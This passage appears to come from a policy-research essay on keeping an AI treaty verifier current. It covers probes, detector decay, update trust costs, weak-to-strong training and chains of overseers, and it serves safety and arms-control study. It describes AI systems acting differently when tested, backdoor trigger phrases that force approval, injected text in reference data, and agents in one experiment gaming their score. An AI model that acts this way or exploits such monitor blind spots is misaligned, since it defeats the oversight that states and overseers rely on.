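Detecting that a system behaves differently under test requires comparing two runs, so the limit on single records applies here too. The verifier also needs records of ordinary use, like those Hsu and Arnesen had. A re-run provides this comparison only if the system does not recognise it as another test.

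### Tools fitted to one model's internals

A verifier could also look inside the monitored system. A *probe* is a small program that reads the numbers a model computes while it works, its *activations*, and estimates whether, for example, the model is being deceptive. In the simplest version, the activations form a list *h*, and the probe calculates

score = w · h + b

Researchers choose the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that the score is high for examples labelled deceptive and low for those labelled honest. Business Today reports that OpenAI uses probes as the first layer of its monitoring, followed by models that review reasoning and tool use.

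The weights *w* only make sense for the model the researchers fitted them on. Another model's list of numbers may have a different length, and even if the length is the same, the thousandth number may represent something different. A frozen probe is therefore useless for a new system, however capable the rest of the verifier is.

The parties could instead freeze the fitting procedure, meaning the examples, the software and the accuracy that a new probe must reach. They would then fit a probe to each new system without renegotiating the method. This requires access to the system's activations and reliable examples of its honest and deceptive behaviour. Such examples are hard to get from a system that recognises when it is being tested.

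### How quickly other fixed detectors decay

Nobody has measured how a treaty verifier ages, but researchers have tested other fixed detectors on newer material. In *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one collection of fake videos and tested it on another, made with techniques they treat as six months newer. Its detection rate fell from 98.7% to 64.2%. The same simple design caught 99.2% of the newer fakes after the team trained it on them, so the fall came from a lack of newer examples rather than a lack of capability.

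Progress in making fakes may not explain the whole drop. A detector trained on the newer collection wrongly flagged 24% of the real videos in the older one, so the two collections differ in other ways too.

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) covers a longer period and uses images that people posted on X. The table shows the share of AI-generated images that two specialised detectors and two general models recognised.

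| System | Type | Early 2023 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | Specialised detector | 75% | 39% |
| BFree | Specialised detector | 71% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 27B | General model | 82% | 62% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | General model | 61% | 46% |

The general models lost less, although their training data may have included some of the older images. False alarms stayed fairly stable for all the systems. This pattern is awkward for a treaty because, without planted test cases, compliance seems to improve when a verifier misses more violations but raises no more false alarms.

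Malware detectors decay at very different speeds. In *Moirae* (2026), a detector trained on Android apps from 2011 to 2016 was 92% accurate on 2017 apps but only 62% accurate on 2021 apps. In *AsmRAG* (2026), the older detector EMBER fell only from 0.948 to 0.905 over about 18 months, on a score that combines missed cases and false alarms and where 1 is perfect. Decay also varied with the test data in *LAMDA* (2025), which found strong decay on its own collection of Android apps but only modest changes from year to year on another.

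*The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) examined fakes from 21 generators released between 2016 and 2024. After controlling for how well the detector could recognise each generator's fakes, it found that release date had no significant effect on how reliable the detector's confidence scores were. A frozen verifier's decay would likewise depend on which systems it monitors, not on age alone, and a major change in their architecture could matter more than a year of gradual improvement.

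The comparison with treaty verification is loose because most of these detectors look for quickly changing surface patterns in images or software, while a verifier based on a general model can use broader knowledge and written rules. The experiments suggest that fixed detectors lose accuracy as the material they check changes, but don't provide a monthly rate of loss for setting the update schedule.

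These results may also understate the problem, because the fake videos came from generators that nobody had designed to fool that detector. But a frozen verifier doesn't change, so the systems it monitors have time to study it and adapt their behavior to what it misses.

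## What does each update cost in trust?

An update would take that time away, because a cheater who has learned what one version misses has to start again with the next. But updating would also undo part of what the parties gained by freezing the verifier.

### What the parties lose

The most visible cost is the inspection, which both states have to repeat in full and which delays the new version's entry into service.

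An update also gives each side a new opportunity to tamper, because someone has to build, transport and install the new version. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues warn in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) that joint work on AI safety can allow a rival to place backdoors in shared infrastructure. Comparing the new version's hash with the old one would not expose a backdoor, because both sides expect an update to change the hash.

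One state may also understand the new version better than the other. If one of them trained it, that state's engineers will know its weaknesses from long experience, while the other state's inspectors will have had a few weeks with it. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently against objective standards. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) find no equivalent for AI, because methods for reading a network's internal workings do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept. The less experienced side therefore has to learn mainly from tests, and it may not know which tests to run.

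An update can also reopen settled thresholds. Suppose the old version flags any case with an estimated violation probability of at least 0.7. If the new version tends to give 0.8 where the old one gave 0.6, keeping the threshold at 0.7 makes the verifier stricter, but changing it invites each side to push for the number it prefers. The parties can avoid this by agreeing on a result instead of a threshold. For example, technicians could set the threshold so that the new version flags 1% of an agreed set of honest cases.

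An update may also cast doubt on earlier verdicts. If the new version flags a record that the old one passed, one state will want to reopen the case and the other will cite the original verdict. The agreement needs a rule for such cases before the first update, while neither state knows which of them it will favour.

### Starting the count again

The last loss, that of the track record, is the easiest to calculate. If a verifier makes no errors in *n* trials, its error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so 3,000 clean trials support a limit of 0.1%. A new version starts with no trials, and after 30 clean ones its limit is still about 10%. If the record includes one error, supporting the 0.1% limit takes about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000.

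If the parties slip 20 test cases a week into the verifier's work, 3,000 trials take almost three years. A version replaced after six months will have completed 520 trials, enough for a limit of about 0.6%. Frequent updates thus prevent any version from building a long record in service.

The parties can speed this up by running thousands of test cases before the new version enters service, since computing time is cheap. Good cases are harder to get. Their answers must be known, and they must resemble what a cheater would do now. The people who built the new version must also not have seen them, since they could otherwise train it to pass the test.

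A long record also contains fewer relevant cases when the parties ask a narrower question. If only 150 of the 3,000 cases were violations, the limit on the share of violations that the verifier misses is 2%. If those 150 were spread evenly over ten methods of cheating, the limit for each method is roughly 20%.

### Replaying old cases

The parties can recover part of the record by giving both versions the same past cases and counting how often they disagree. This works even for real cases in which nobody knows the right answer. Whenever the new version makes an error, either the old version made the same error or the two disagree. If the old version's error rate on these cases is *q* and the two versions disagree on a share *d* of them, then

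new error rate ≤ q + d

Suppose the verifier has judged 50,000 real cases, and its record supports an error rate of at most 0.1%, or 50 errors. The new version disagrees with it on 60 of those cases (0.12%), so the new version's error rate on the 50,000 cases is at most 0.22%.

Human inspectors can improve on this by reading only the 60 disagreements. With yes-or-no verdicts, exactly one version is right in each case. If the old version was wrong in 45 and the new one in 15, the two versions share at most 50 − 45 = 5 errors, so the new version made at most 5 + 15 = 20, or 0.04%. This shows that the new version is better without anyone reading the other 49,940 cases. But the inspectors have also found 45 wrong verdicts that the parties had already acted on, so the same check that supports the new version can increase doubt about earlier verdicts.

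Replaying only a sample takes less work, but *d* is then an estimate. If the versions agree on all of 3,000 sampled cases, *d* is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Adding this to the limit on the old error rate gives a limit of 0.2% on the new one. Each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the parties can be only 90% confident in their sum.

Replay also needs old evidence, but the verifier retains nothing and the operator may have promised to delete the other side's data. Each state could store its own evidence and give the other only the hashes. It can later load the files for the replay, and the other state can use the hashes to check that they are unaltered. A state could still claim to have lost an inconvenient file, so the agreement has to specify what happens if it does.

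The bound doesn't cover kinds of case that are missing from the replay. A new version could agree with the old one on every past case and still approve any log that contains a certain secret phrase. Replay also misses flaws that both versions share, perhaps because the old one helped to train the new one. If 5% of future cases are of a new kind and the new version gets all of them wrong, its overall error rate is at least 5%, however well it did on the replay. This is a serious limitation, because new kinds of case are the main reason for updating. The parties need fresh test cases to find out whether the new version handles them better, since replay only shows that it has not become worse at the old work.

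### How Open Skies replaced its film cameras

States have had to update an agreed verification instrument before. Under the Treaty on Open Skies, which entered into force in 2002, members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory and take photographs. The members had agreed on a resolution limit of 30 centimetres, which is enough to recognise a tank but not its antenna. The cameras originally used film, and when film became obsolete, the members had to approve digital ones. Hartwig Spitzer, a physicist who followed the treaty from the beginning, describes the change in *Cooperative transparency* (2019) and *The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime* (2018).

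| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2000 | A manufacturer presents a large digital camera for aerial mapping |
| 2006 | The treaty's sensor group begins intensive work on digital cameras |
| May 2010 | The members adopt rules for certifying them |
| 2013 | Russia presents the first digital system for certification |
| July 2014 | The Russian system makes its first treaty flight |
| April 2020 | The American system, ordered in 2016, is still in testing |

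Certifying a camera takes considerable technical work. A member first flies tests to find the altitude at which its camera reaches the 30-centimetre limit. It then submits the documentation, demonstrates the procedure to the other members, answers remaining questions at a meeting, and repeats the demonstration at the formal certification. About 300 flight and ground tests over three years preceded a 2016 certification that 64 experts from 22 countries attended, according to Ruaviation, a Russian aviation site. When Russia submitted data for the digital camera on its Tu-154 aircraft that year, the US State Department said this started a certification period of at least 120 days (UNIAN's *US to review compliance of Russia's new digital sensor*).

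Even so, waiting for a single signature caused one of the longest delays, when the United States took eight months to sign for Russia's first digital system. Spitzer attributes this to American agencies that suspected the camera could gather more information than a film camera. Other officials eventually persuaded them that 30 centimetres on a digital sensor is the same as 30 centimetres on film.

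The parties tested sharpness objectively by photographing black and white bars on the ground and finding the narrowest ones they could tell apart. But this test couldn't settle how much a state gained from having the pictures in colour and digital form. The argument resumed in 2016, when the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that digital techniques gave Russia a significant advantage. State Department and Joint Chiefs of Staff officials disagreed, seeing no capability beyond what the treaty allowed. Brookings' *The case for open skies* suggests that the dispute was really about whether the treaty was worth keeping.

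Open Nuclear Network's *An Open Question* (2022) explains that decisions about new types of sensor had to be unanimous. Unrelated disputes could therefore block them. From January 2011 to July 2012, the treaty's commission could not decide anything because Greece and Turkey disagreed over how its agenda should mention Cyprus. In 2018, the US Congress barred spending on American participation in votes on infrared and radar sensors unless the president certified that Russia was fully complying with the treaty, although Donald Trump reserved the right to disregard such conditions. A verifier shared by two states has the same weakness, because either state can withhold its approval of an update to get something else. The agreement should therefore specify what happens if they cannot agree, such as whether the old version stays in service or its approval expires.

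Several things made the change easier. The members could approve new versions of existing sensor types without amending the treaty, which would have required ratification in every country. Any member could buy approved cameras on the open market, and both the observing and the observed state received copies of the pictures. An AI update would be easier to accept under similar conditions, with both sides able to run the new version in their own countries.

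### An instrument from the 1970s

Another way to reduce the need for trust is to build an instrument simple enough for both sides to understand completely. Nuclear weapons experts have wanted such a device for decades, one that would measure the radiation from a sealed container and show only whether the contents match a real warhead, without revealing the warhead's design. The warhead's owner must be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that the owner cannot make it pass a fake. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that almost thirty years of research had not produced a device that satisfied both.

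Their own prototype used an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern chip. Hobbyists have photographed and rebuilt the whole circuit, and Kütt said that scientists could "literally check every transistor" (Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019)). The program takes up about 4,000 bytes. It sorts the gamma rays into 12 energy ranges and compares the counts *M* with those of a trusted reference warhead *T*, called the *template*:

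χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

The object passes if the result is below an agreed threshold. Each measurement takes two to three minutes. The results never overlapped in 150 measurements of a valid test object and 150 of an invalid one. By the 3/*n* rule, this supports error rates below 2% for these two objects, which were weak laboratory sources, not warheads.

The old chip was good enough because the task does not get harder. The prototype produced essentially the same spectrum as a modern detector when both measured an identical source. An AI verifier that has to exercise judgement cannot be simplified in this way. Even a small language model, with 7 billion weights, has more than 1.5 million times as many weights as the 6502 has transistors, and nobody can say what each weight does. But the verifier's fixed-rule checks, such as comparing hashes and adding up chip-hours, could run on a separate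 simple device, so that updating the model would not require updating the device.

Kütt and Glaser also argue that the chip's age makes a backdoor implausible, because someone in the 1970s would have had to plant it for use against an inspection device that nobody had yet designed. The AI equivalent would be a model that its developer published before anyone proposed the treaty. The first verifier could have this advantage, but later versions could not, because their builders would know that rival states might use them. Later versions would therefore need closer inspection than the first, even if they were technically similar to it.

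### Waiting for a certificate

In civilian security, updating often means waiting in a queue. US government agencies that encrypt data need cryptographic modules validated under the FIPS 140 standard. A laboratory tests the software or hardware, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then reviews the laboratory's report. According to NIST's *Modules In Process List*, reviewers take up each report as resources become available, and the vendor or the laboratory may also be responsible for part of the wait.

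NIST began accepting modules for FIPS 140-3, the current version of the standard, in 2022, but only 19 had finished by February 2024 (Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*). NIST then offered interim certificates based on a less rigorous review. These are valid for two years instead of the usual five, according to atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*. The testing laboratory atsec thought the queue had become much shorter. But in October 2025 conference slides, Lawlor (2025) still put the wait at about 13 to 15 months and judged that the interim certificates had not shortened it significantly.

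If the frontier advances 15 ECI points a year, a verifier that waited that long would be 16 to 19 points behind it on its first day in service. NIST was aiming to eliminate the queue by the middle of 2026, but the queue still existed in May. That month, Archer (2026) announced in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* that another module had joined it, though he also credited NIST with continued work on the backlog.

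Developers do not stop work while they wait for validation. The maintainers of the programming language Go released version 1.26.0 of their cryptographic module before they could submit its validation report, which had to wait for another certificate (Geomys' *Go FIPS 140-3*). If a new version repairs a flaw, customers who may use only validated modules must keep using the flawed one until the new one is certified. The parties to an AI treaty would be in the same position if someone discovered a trick that fooled their verifier. A repaired version might be ready within days, but the old one would stay in service for months while at least one side knew its weakness.

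An interim approval would help in such an emergency. The parties could agree in advance that a repair may enter service after a short inspection, and that its approval ends after, say, 90 days unless both sides complete a full inspection. The expiry date prevents a hurried approval from becoming permanent. During those 90 days, the parties could run the old version alongside the repaired one and have people examine every case where the two disagree.

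### When refusing to update costs more

One could argue that updates build trust rather than reduce it. Rivals may come to trust each other by updating the verifier together on a regular schedule, and refusing to update it may destroy trust once everyone knows it is outdated.

Open Skies provides some support for this view. Its sensor group did not function for more than seven years, and by 2005 the treaty's recording standards were archaic (OSCE's *Report to the 2010 Review Conference* (2010)). Three of the technical decisions were due to expire at the end of that year. The group rewrote them one after another and began testing new procedures in joint workshops before adopting them. Simmons (2010), the group's chairman, said in *Transition to the Digital Future* that eight years of flying together had made the members familiar with each other's procedures.

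Later approvals also seem to have become easier. In September 2018, Russia presented a new aircraft, the Tu-214, with the same type of digital camera that the United States had taken eight months to sign off on. The United States again declined to sign with the others, and a senior official told the Senate that it had needed to consult additional technical experts. This time it signed about two weeks later, on 24 September, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty*. Two approvals of one camera are little evidence, though, and Simmons had an interest in describing his group's work as a success. Good working relations between experts also didn't stop the United States from leaving the treaty for political reasons in 2020, or Russia in 2021.

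Keeping the old instrument also caused problems. By 2010, Kodak had announced it was discontinuing two of the three types of film it made for Open Skies. The US Air Force later described its film cameras as unreliable and increasingly expensive to maintain. An AI verifier's weights do not wear out, but its verdicts become less reassuring as it falls behind, and we can calculate by how much.

Suppose one state thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is cheating. The verifier catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of honest cases. If it reports that the other state is complying, the first state should lower its estimate to 1.1%. If the verifier is out of date and catches only 47% of violations, the same report should lower the estimate only to 5.6%.

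Now suppose the parties can replace the old verifier with a new one that they do not fully trust. They think it is equally likely to catch 90% of violations or, because of an undiscovered flaw, only 30%. On average it catches 60%, so a report of compliance lowers the estimate to 4.3%. A new version that may be flawed can therefore reassure a state more than an old one that it knows to be weak.

This changes if the other state planted the flaw. It would be most likely to do so if it intended to cheat, so in the cases that matter the verifier would catch only 30% of violations. A report of compliance would then lower the estimated chance of a violation only to 7.3%, and keeping the old verifier would be better. The argument for regular updates is therefore strong when both sides, or someone they both trust, control how the new version is built, but weak when one side supplies it and the other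 cannot examine its training. A fixed schedule helps in either case because if a state proposes an unscheduled update, the other has reason to ask why it wants one now. How often to update depends on how the loss of trust compares with the harm from delay.

### Keeping the model and changing the reference data

The warhead instrument's processor and program stay the same, but inspectors load a different template for each type of warhead. An AI verifier could use a similar compromise, with a frozen core (its weights, programs and basic instructions) and a separate file of reference data that the parties update by agreement. The file might contain the serial numbers of declared chips, the current limit on training operations, or descriptions of newly discovered tricks.

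| What changes | How both sides can check the change | What they have to test again |
|---|---|---|
| List of declared chips | Compare it with factory and shipping records | Very little, if an ordinary program reads the list |
| Decision threshold | Apply the agreed rule for setting it | Cases that score between the old and new thresholds |
| Description of a new trick | Read every line that has been added | Past cases by replay, and new examples of the trick |
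| The model's weights | Test the model's behaviour | Everything |

People can read most of these changes. A new entry might be half a page long, while a new model consists of billions of numbers. If something goes wrong, the parties can remove the entry and return to the earlier version, whose track record remains valid. They can also replay past cases with and without the entry to see exactly which verdicts it changes. If an entry about disguised training code also changed verdicts on chip inventories, that would need an explanation.

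Reference data can still be dangerous, because anyone who supplies a false template can make every similar fake pass. Kütt and Glaser therefore suggest recording the template from a warhead picked at random from a missile or other delivery system while inspectors watch. The template can also be secret. Glaser gives the 12 numbers for a 4.5-kilogram ball of plutonium and notes that the corresponding numbers for a warhead would be highly sensitive.

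A verifier that is a language model adds a further risk, because it may treat any text it reads as an instruction. A description of a trick could contain a phrase that makes the verifier approve whatever follows, and replaying old cases would not reveal this if none of them triggered it. The parties can reduce the risk by allowing only numbers and fixed fields where possible, keeping free text short, and requiring both sides to sign every entry. The side that did not propose an entry could also rewrite it in plain words, which would probably remove a carefully chosen phrase.

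The arrangement depends on states reporting the tricks they discover. A state has good reason to report a trick it fears the other might use, but not one it might want to use itself. Rewarding independent researchers who fool a copy of the verifier would make the file less dependent on the two governments, but publishing that copy would also help cheaters practise.

Better reference data only help a verifier that can use them. An added instruction helped the monitors in Xu's experiment because they could recognise the wrong kind of data once told to look for it. A verifier that cannot follow the logic of a long program will gain much less from a description of how such programs hide things. The parties can test whether a description is enough by adding it to a test copy of the verifier and giving the copy new examples of the trick. If the copy still misses them, the verifier needs a new model.

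## Can the old verifier train or vouch for its replacement?

When the verifier needs a new model, most of the work of establishing trust in it comes from starting the inspection again. The parties could avoid some of that work if the old verifier, which both sides already trust, helped bring in the new one. It could act as a teacher, labelling thousands of past cases as compliant or not so that technicians can use them to train a stronger model. Or it could act as an examiner, testing a finished candidate and recommending whether to approve it. In both roles, a weaker system supervises a stronger one. Researchers have studied teaching far more than examining.

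### Learning from a weaker teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found that a strong language model trained on a weaker model's labels often outperforms the weaker model. Their explanation is that the strong model already knows a lot about the task from its initial training on huge amounts of text, so the labels only need to show it which task to do. If most of the labels correctly separate safe programs from dangerous ones, a model that understands code may recognise the distinction and apply it to programs that the weaker model got wrong.

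The experiment consists of three training runs:

1. The researchers train a small model on correct answers. This weak supervisor then labels new examples and makes some mistakes.
2. They train a large model on the supervisor's labels.
3. They train the same large model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done.

The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) compares the three results:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

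If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the large model trained on its labels is right 72% of the time, and the same model trained on correct answers is right 80% of the time, PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. PGR is 0 if the large model only matches its supervisor, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct answers.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. The results differed a lot by task.

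| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | As the student gets larger | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rises | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 when the gap was small | Falls | Training through models of intermediate size |
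| Predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Changes little | Extra training on the conversations without labels |

The confidence reward had the largest effect. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. But the students learned the least on the third task, which is the closest to a verifier's open-ended judgement. These models are several generations old, so the differences between tasks are more informative than the exact figures.

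The students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. When a student was much stronger than its supervisor, it often improved at first and then got worse because it was learning these mistakes. On the language questions, stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 0.15. Burns and colleagues call this cheating, because finding that moment requires correct answers that the supervisors of a superhuman model would not have. Treaty parties have some correct answers from their planted test cases, so in this respect they are better off than the experiment assumes.

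### How many labels, and how large a gap

Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) later explained some of this mathematically in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They studied a simple case where teacher and student fit the same kind of linear formula and neither has more capacity. The student can still beat the teacher, but only if the number of examples the teacher labels is within a certain range. With too few, the student doesn't learn the task, and with too many, it also learns the teacher's errors. When they gave the student more capacity, some settings still had an upper limit on useful labels, while in others more labels always helped. A linear formula is much simpler than a language model, but they cite a large study by Busbridge and colleagues in which too many teacher labels also eliminated a language model student's advantage.

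Even if a verifier has judged 50,000 cases, its successor should therefore not necessarily be trained on all of those labels. The parties could train several candidates on different numbers of labels and compare the candidates on cases whose answers people have checked.

They could also use several teachers. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, proved an inequality of the form

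student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit + ε

where the misfit measures how much the student's predictions differ from the teacher's. The remainder ε is small when the student comes close to the average of the teachers that could have produced it, instead of copying the peculiarities of the one it had. The researchers suggest approximating this average with an ensemble, a group of separately trained teachers. For a treaty, this would have the additional benefit that a bias in one of five teachers would show up as disagreement with the other four.

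The size of the gap also matters. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) trained the same student, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, on labels from two teachers. The weaker teacher, GPT-2, answered 65 to 67% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, and the stronger one, a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, answered 79 to 84% correctly. In the paper's "selective" method, the student uses the teacher's labels only for questions it probably cannot answer itself, and its own answers for the rest.

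| Questions | Plain training, GPT-2 as teacher | Plain training, Qwen as teacher | Selective training, GPT-2 as teacher | Selective training, Qwen as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| BoolQ (reading) | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| CosmosQA (common sense) | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The smaller gap raised PGR only on BoolQ with plain training, but on all three datasets with the selective method. Even when PGR stays the same, the student is more accurate because it learns from a better teacher. On CosmosQA with plain training, PGR was 0.21 with both gaps, but the student's accuracy rose from 72% to 81%.

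A large gap between teacher and student can also make a good method harmful. When GPT-2 was the teacher, the confidence reward from 2023 left the student less accurate on BoolQ than GPT-2 itself. With the stronger teacher, the same reward helped, and PGR reached 0.33. Successive versions of a verifier would probably be much closer in ability than the extremes in these experiments, which favours using the old one as a teacher, as long as the update doesn't come so late that the old one has fallen far behind.

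### AI agents as method developers

The method matters as much as the gap, and AI systems have begun to search for better methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to raise PGR. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The task was again to predict which chatbot answer people prefer. Two human researchers had spent seven days adjusting four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

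That is close to perfect on the kind of task where Burns and colleagues had the least success, though with different models and data. But the agents could submit unlimited attempts to a server that returned their PGR, which it needed the correct answers to calculate. Their methods also worked less well on other tasks. The best one scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, while the second best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the student worse than its teacher on code. The technical report on the experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, also describes a later test of one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's regular training systems. The method added half a point, which is within the noise. The researchers suspect that they extracted the model's opinions too crudely, but they had tested only one idea.

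Some agents tried to raise the score without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually right and told the student to pick it, ignoring the teacher. On the coding task, another ran the programs to see whether they worked. The researchers found and disqualified these entries.

A second study tested whether agents could correct specific faults, which is closer to what a treaty needs. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 each worked on one of ten known faults, such as deception or sycophancy. They were not allowed to train a model to imitate a stronger one, so any improvement had to come from the method. The best methods significantly reduced the faults and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods could outperform ideas from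 28 human researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop one.

The parties could therefore develop a training recipe on models small enough for both sides to examine, and then apply it to the successor. But the restriction to "well-characterized" matters, because the agents had a definite fault to reduce and a way to measure it. The parties can't write a test for a hidden bias they don't suspect.

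### The student in these experiments is cooperative

All these experiments test whether a weak supervisor can draw out a strong model's knowledge. None of the strong models was trying to mislead its supervisor, so a PGR of 0.97 does not measure how well the weak model would detect the strong one's lies.

PGR is also an average, so it can hide a bias. Suppose the old verifier misses 6% of violations by each of two states, A and B, and a model trained on correct answers would miss 2%. One successor misses 4% of each state's violations, while another misses 8% of A's and none of B's. If the test contains equal numbers of violations by A and B, both successors catch 96% of them and have a PGR of 0.5, but only the first is acceptable to B. Inspectors would notice this bias if they counted the misses for each state separately. They would be less likely to notice a bias linked to something they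 hadn't thought to check, such as programming style.

The best methods rely less on the teacher, which creates a less obvious difficulty. The confidence reward encourages the student to keep its own answer when the label contradicts it. Lang and colleagues replace the teacher's label wherever the student appears to have the right answer. One method in Wen and colleagues' experiment estimates when the teacher tends to be wrong and corrects its labels. These methods are sensible if the student is honest and accurate, but if someone has planted a bias in it, they may keep the teacher from correcting that bias. Relying less on the old verifier therefore reduces the errors its successor inherits, but also weakens the assurance the old verifier was supposed to provide.

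A defender of this approach could reply that the monitored frontier systems may try to evade the verifier, but the successor is not an adversary. The parties choose it, own it and control its training. They can run it a million times on any input, reset it after each test and discard it if they don't like the result. On this view, the experiments are right to use a cooperative student.

This is largely convincing for the training itself, because both states can re-run it in their own data centres and compare the weights, as in compute accounting. Wen and colleagues' training runs took less than two hours each. Training a frontier-sized model this way would take much longer, but this kind of training (*fine-tuning*) still takes far less compute than pretraining, so the states could repeat all of it instead of a sample.

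The reply is weaker for the starting model. A company in one of the two countries probably pretrained it, and the other state may be unable to repeat that work. Fine-tuning on the old verifier's labels may not remove a planted flaw, such as a secret phrase that triggers approval, if none of the training cases contains the phrase. The successor may also recognise when it is being tested, as current frontier models do. The old verifier can therefore help train its replacement, but the parties still need their own reasons to trust the model being trained.

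### The old verifier as examiner

Could the old verifier supply those reasons by examining the candidate? It has an awkward disadvantage here. For yes-or-no verdicts, if the two versions disagree on a share *d* of cases, and the new one is right in a share *s* of these disagreements, then

new error rate = old error rate − d(2s − 1)

Suppose the old verifier is right 90% of the time, its proposed replacement disagrees with it on 10% of cases, and the replacement is right in seven out of ten of those disagreements. The replacement then fixes errors on 7% of cases and adds errors on 3%, so its error rate is 6% instead of 10%. It can improve on the old verifier only by disagreeing with it. But if the old verifier's verdicts are used to grade the replacement, every disagreement counts as a mistake, and the replacement scores 90%, while an exact copy of the old verifier would score 100%.

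Passing candidates based on how often they agree with the old verifier would therefore favour those that have learned nothing new. The old verifier is more useful for finding disagreements that people then resolve, as in the replay of old cases. It can also perform the fixed-rule parts of an approval, such as confirming which data went into training, even if it is less capable than the candidate.

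*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, 2026) raises the broader objection that AI systems could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments without intending to deceive. One reason is that training and selection remove only the mistakes that reviewers notice.

For example, suppose a candidate has 100 flaws and the old verifier can detect 90 of them. Technicians repair every flaw it reports and run it again. The old verifier now finds nothing, which shows that the repairs worked, but ten flaws remain. The technicians would have learned more by setting aside some tests to use only once, at the end, provided that those tests could detect flaws the verifier had missed.

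Bowkis and colleagues also point out that AI systems with shared weights, data or training may make the same mistakes. If two examiners each miss 10% of flaws, they both miss the same 1% when their mistakes are independent, but the same 10% when their blind spots are identical. A verifier and a model trained on its labels are close to the second case. The parties would do better to use the old verifier as a teacher and have people and models that had no part in the training examine the replacement. The paper argues this but does not measure how strongly such mistakes are correlated in practice.

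### A chain of overseers

Supporters of gradual updating have a further argument. Even if a verifier cannot judge a system far above its level, it may be able to judge one slightly above it. Once approved, that system could judge the next. Engels and colleagues call such a chain *nested scalable oversight*. Every link has to hold, so if link *j* succeeds with probability pⱼ, the whole chain succeeds with probability

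P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Three links that each hold 90% of the time give 0.9³, or 73%.

Adding links to a chain makes each step smaller and each link stronger, but it also adds places where the chain can fail. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of links for each of their four games. For a system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, they estimate that the best chain succeeds 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the code audit and 9.4% in the wargame. The debate figure is close to chance level for a two-sided debate. None of these success rates would be high enough for approving a treaty verifier.

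These rates extrapolate the fitted lines beyond the range of the tested models. The code audit figure may be too pessimistic, because the attackers' gains from writing more reliable code should level off. The overseen model also always tried to win, so if the successor is cooperative, its chances of passing through the chain unspoiled are better than these games suggest.

The best number of links depends on how much the task favours the overseer. Let *a* be the overseer's lead in the game over an opponent of equal general ability, and *G* the total gap to be crossed. If each point of general ability adds one point in both roles, a chain of *n* equal steps succeeds with probability

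P(n) = 1 / (1 + 10^((G/n − a)/400))ⁿ

The table applies this to a gap of 400 points.

| Number of links | No lead | Lead of 400 points | Lead of 800 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% | 94.0% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 55.7% | 93.8% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% | 93.2% |

When the overseer has a lead, two links are slightly better than one. Without a lead, each extra link makes things worse, because it adds another contest in which the overseer is the weaker side.

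Engels and colleagues also derived that if the overseer is strongly favoured, the best number of steps approaches G × ln(10)/400, so each step covers 400/ln(10), or about 174 points. If the overseer is strongly disfavoured, a single step is best, however large the gap. At the rates of 75 to 190 Arena points a year from the earlier comparison, 174 points correspond to between 11 and 28 months of progress. Very small steps would therefore weaken the chain even under favourable conditions. This calculation covers only the approval of successors, not the violations that an ageing verifier misses between updates.

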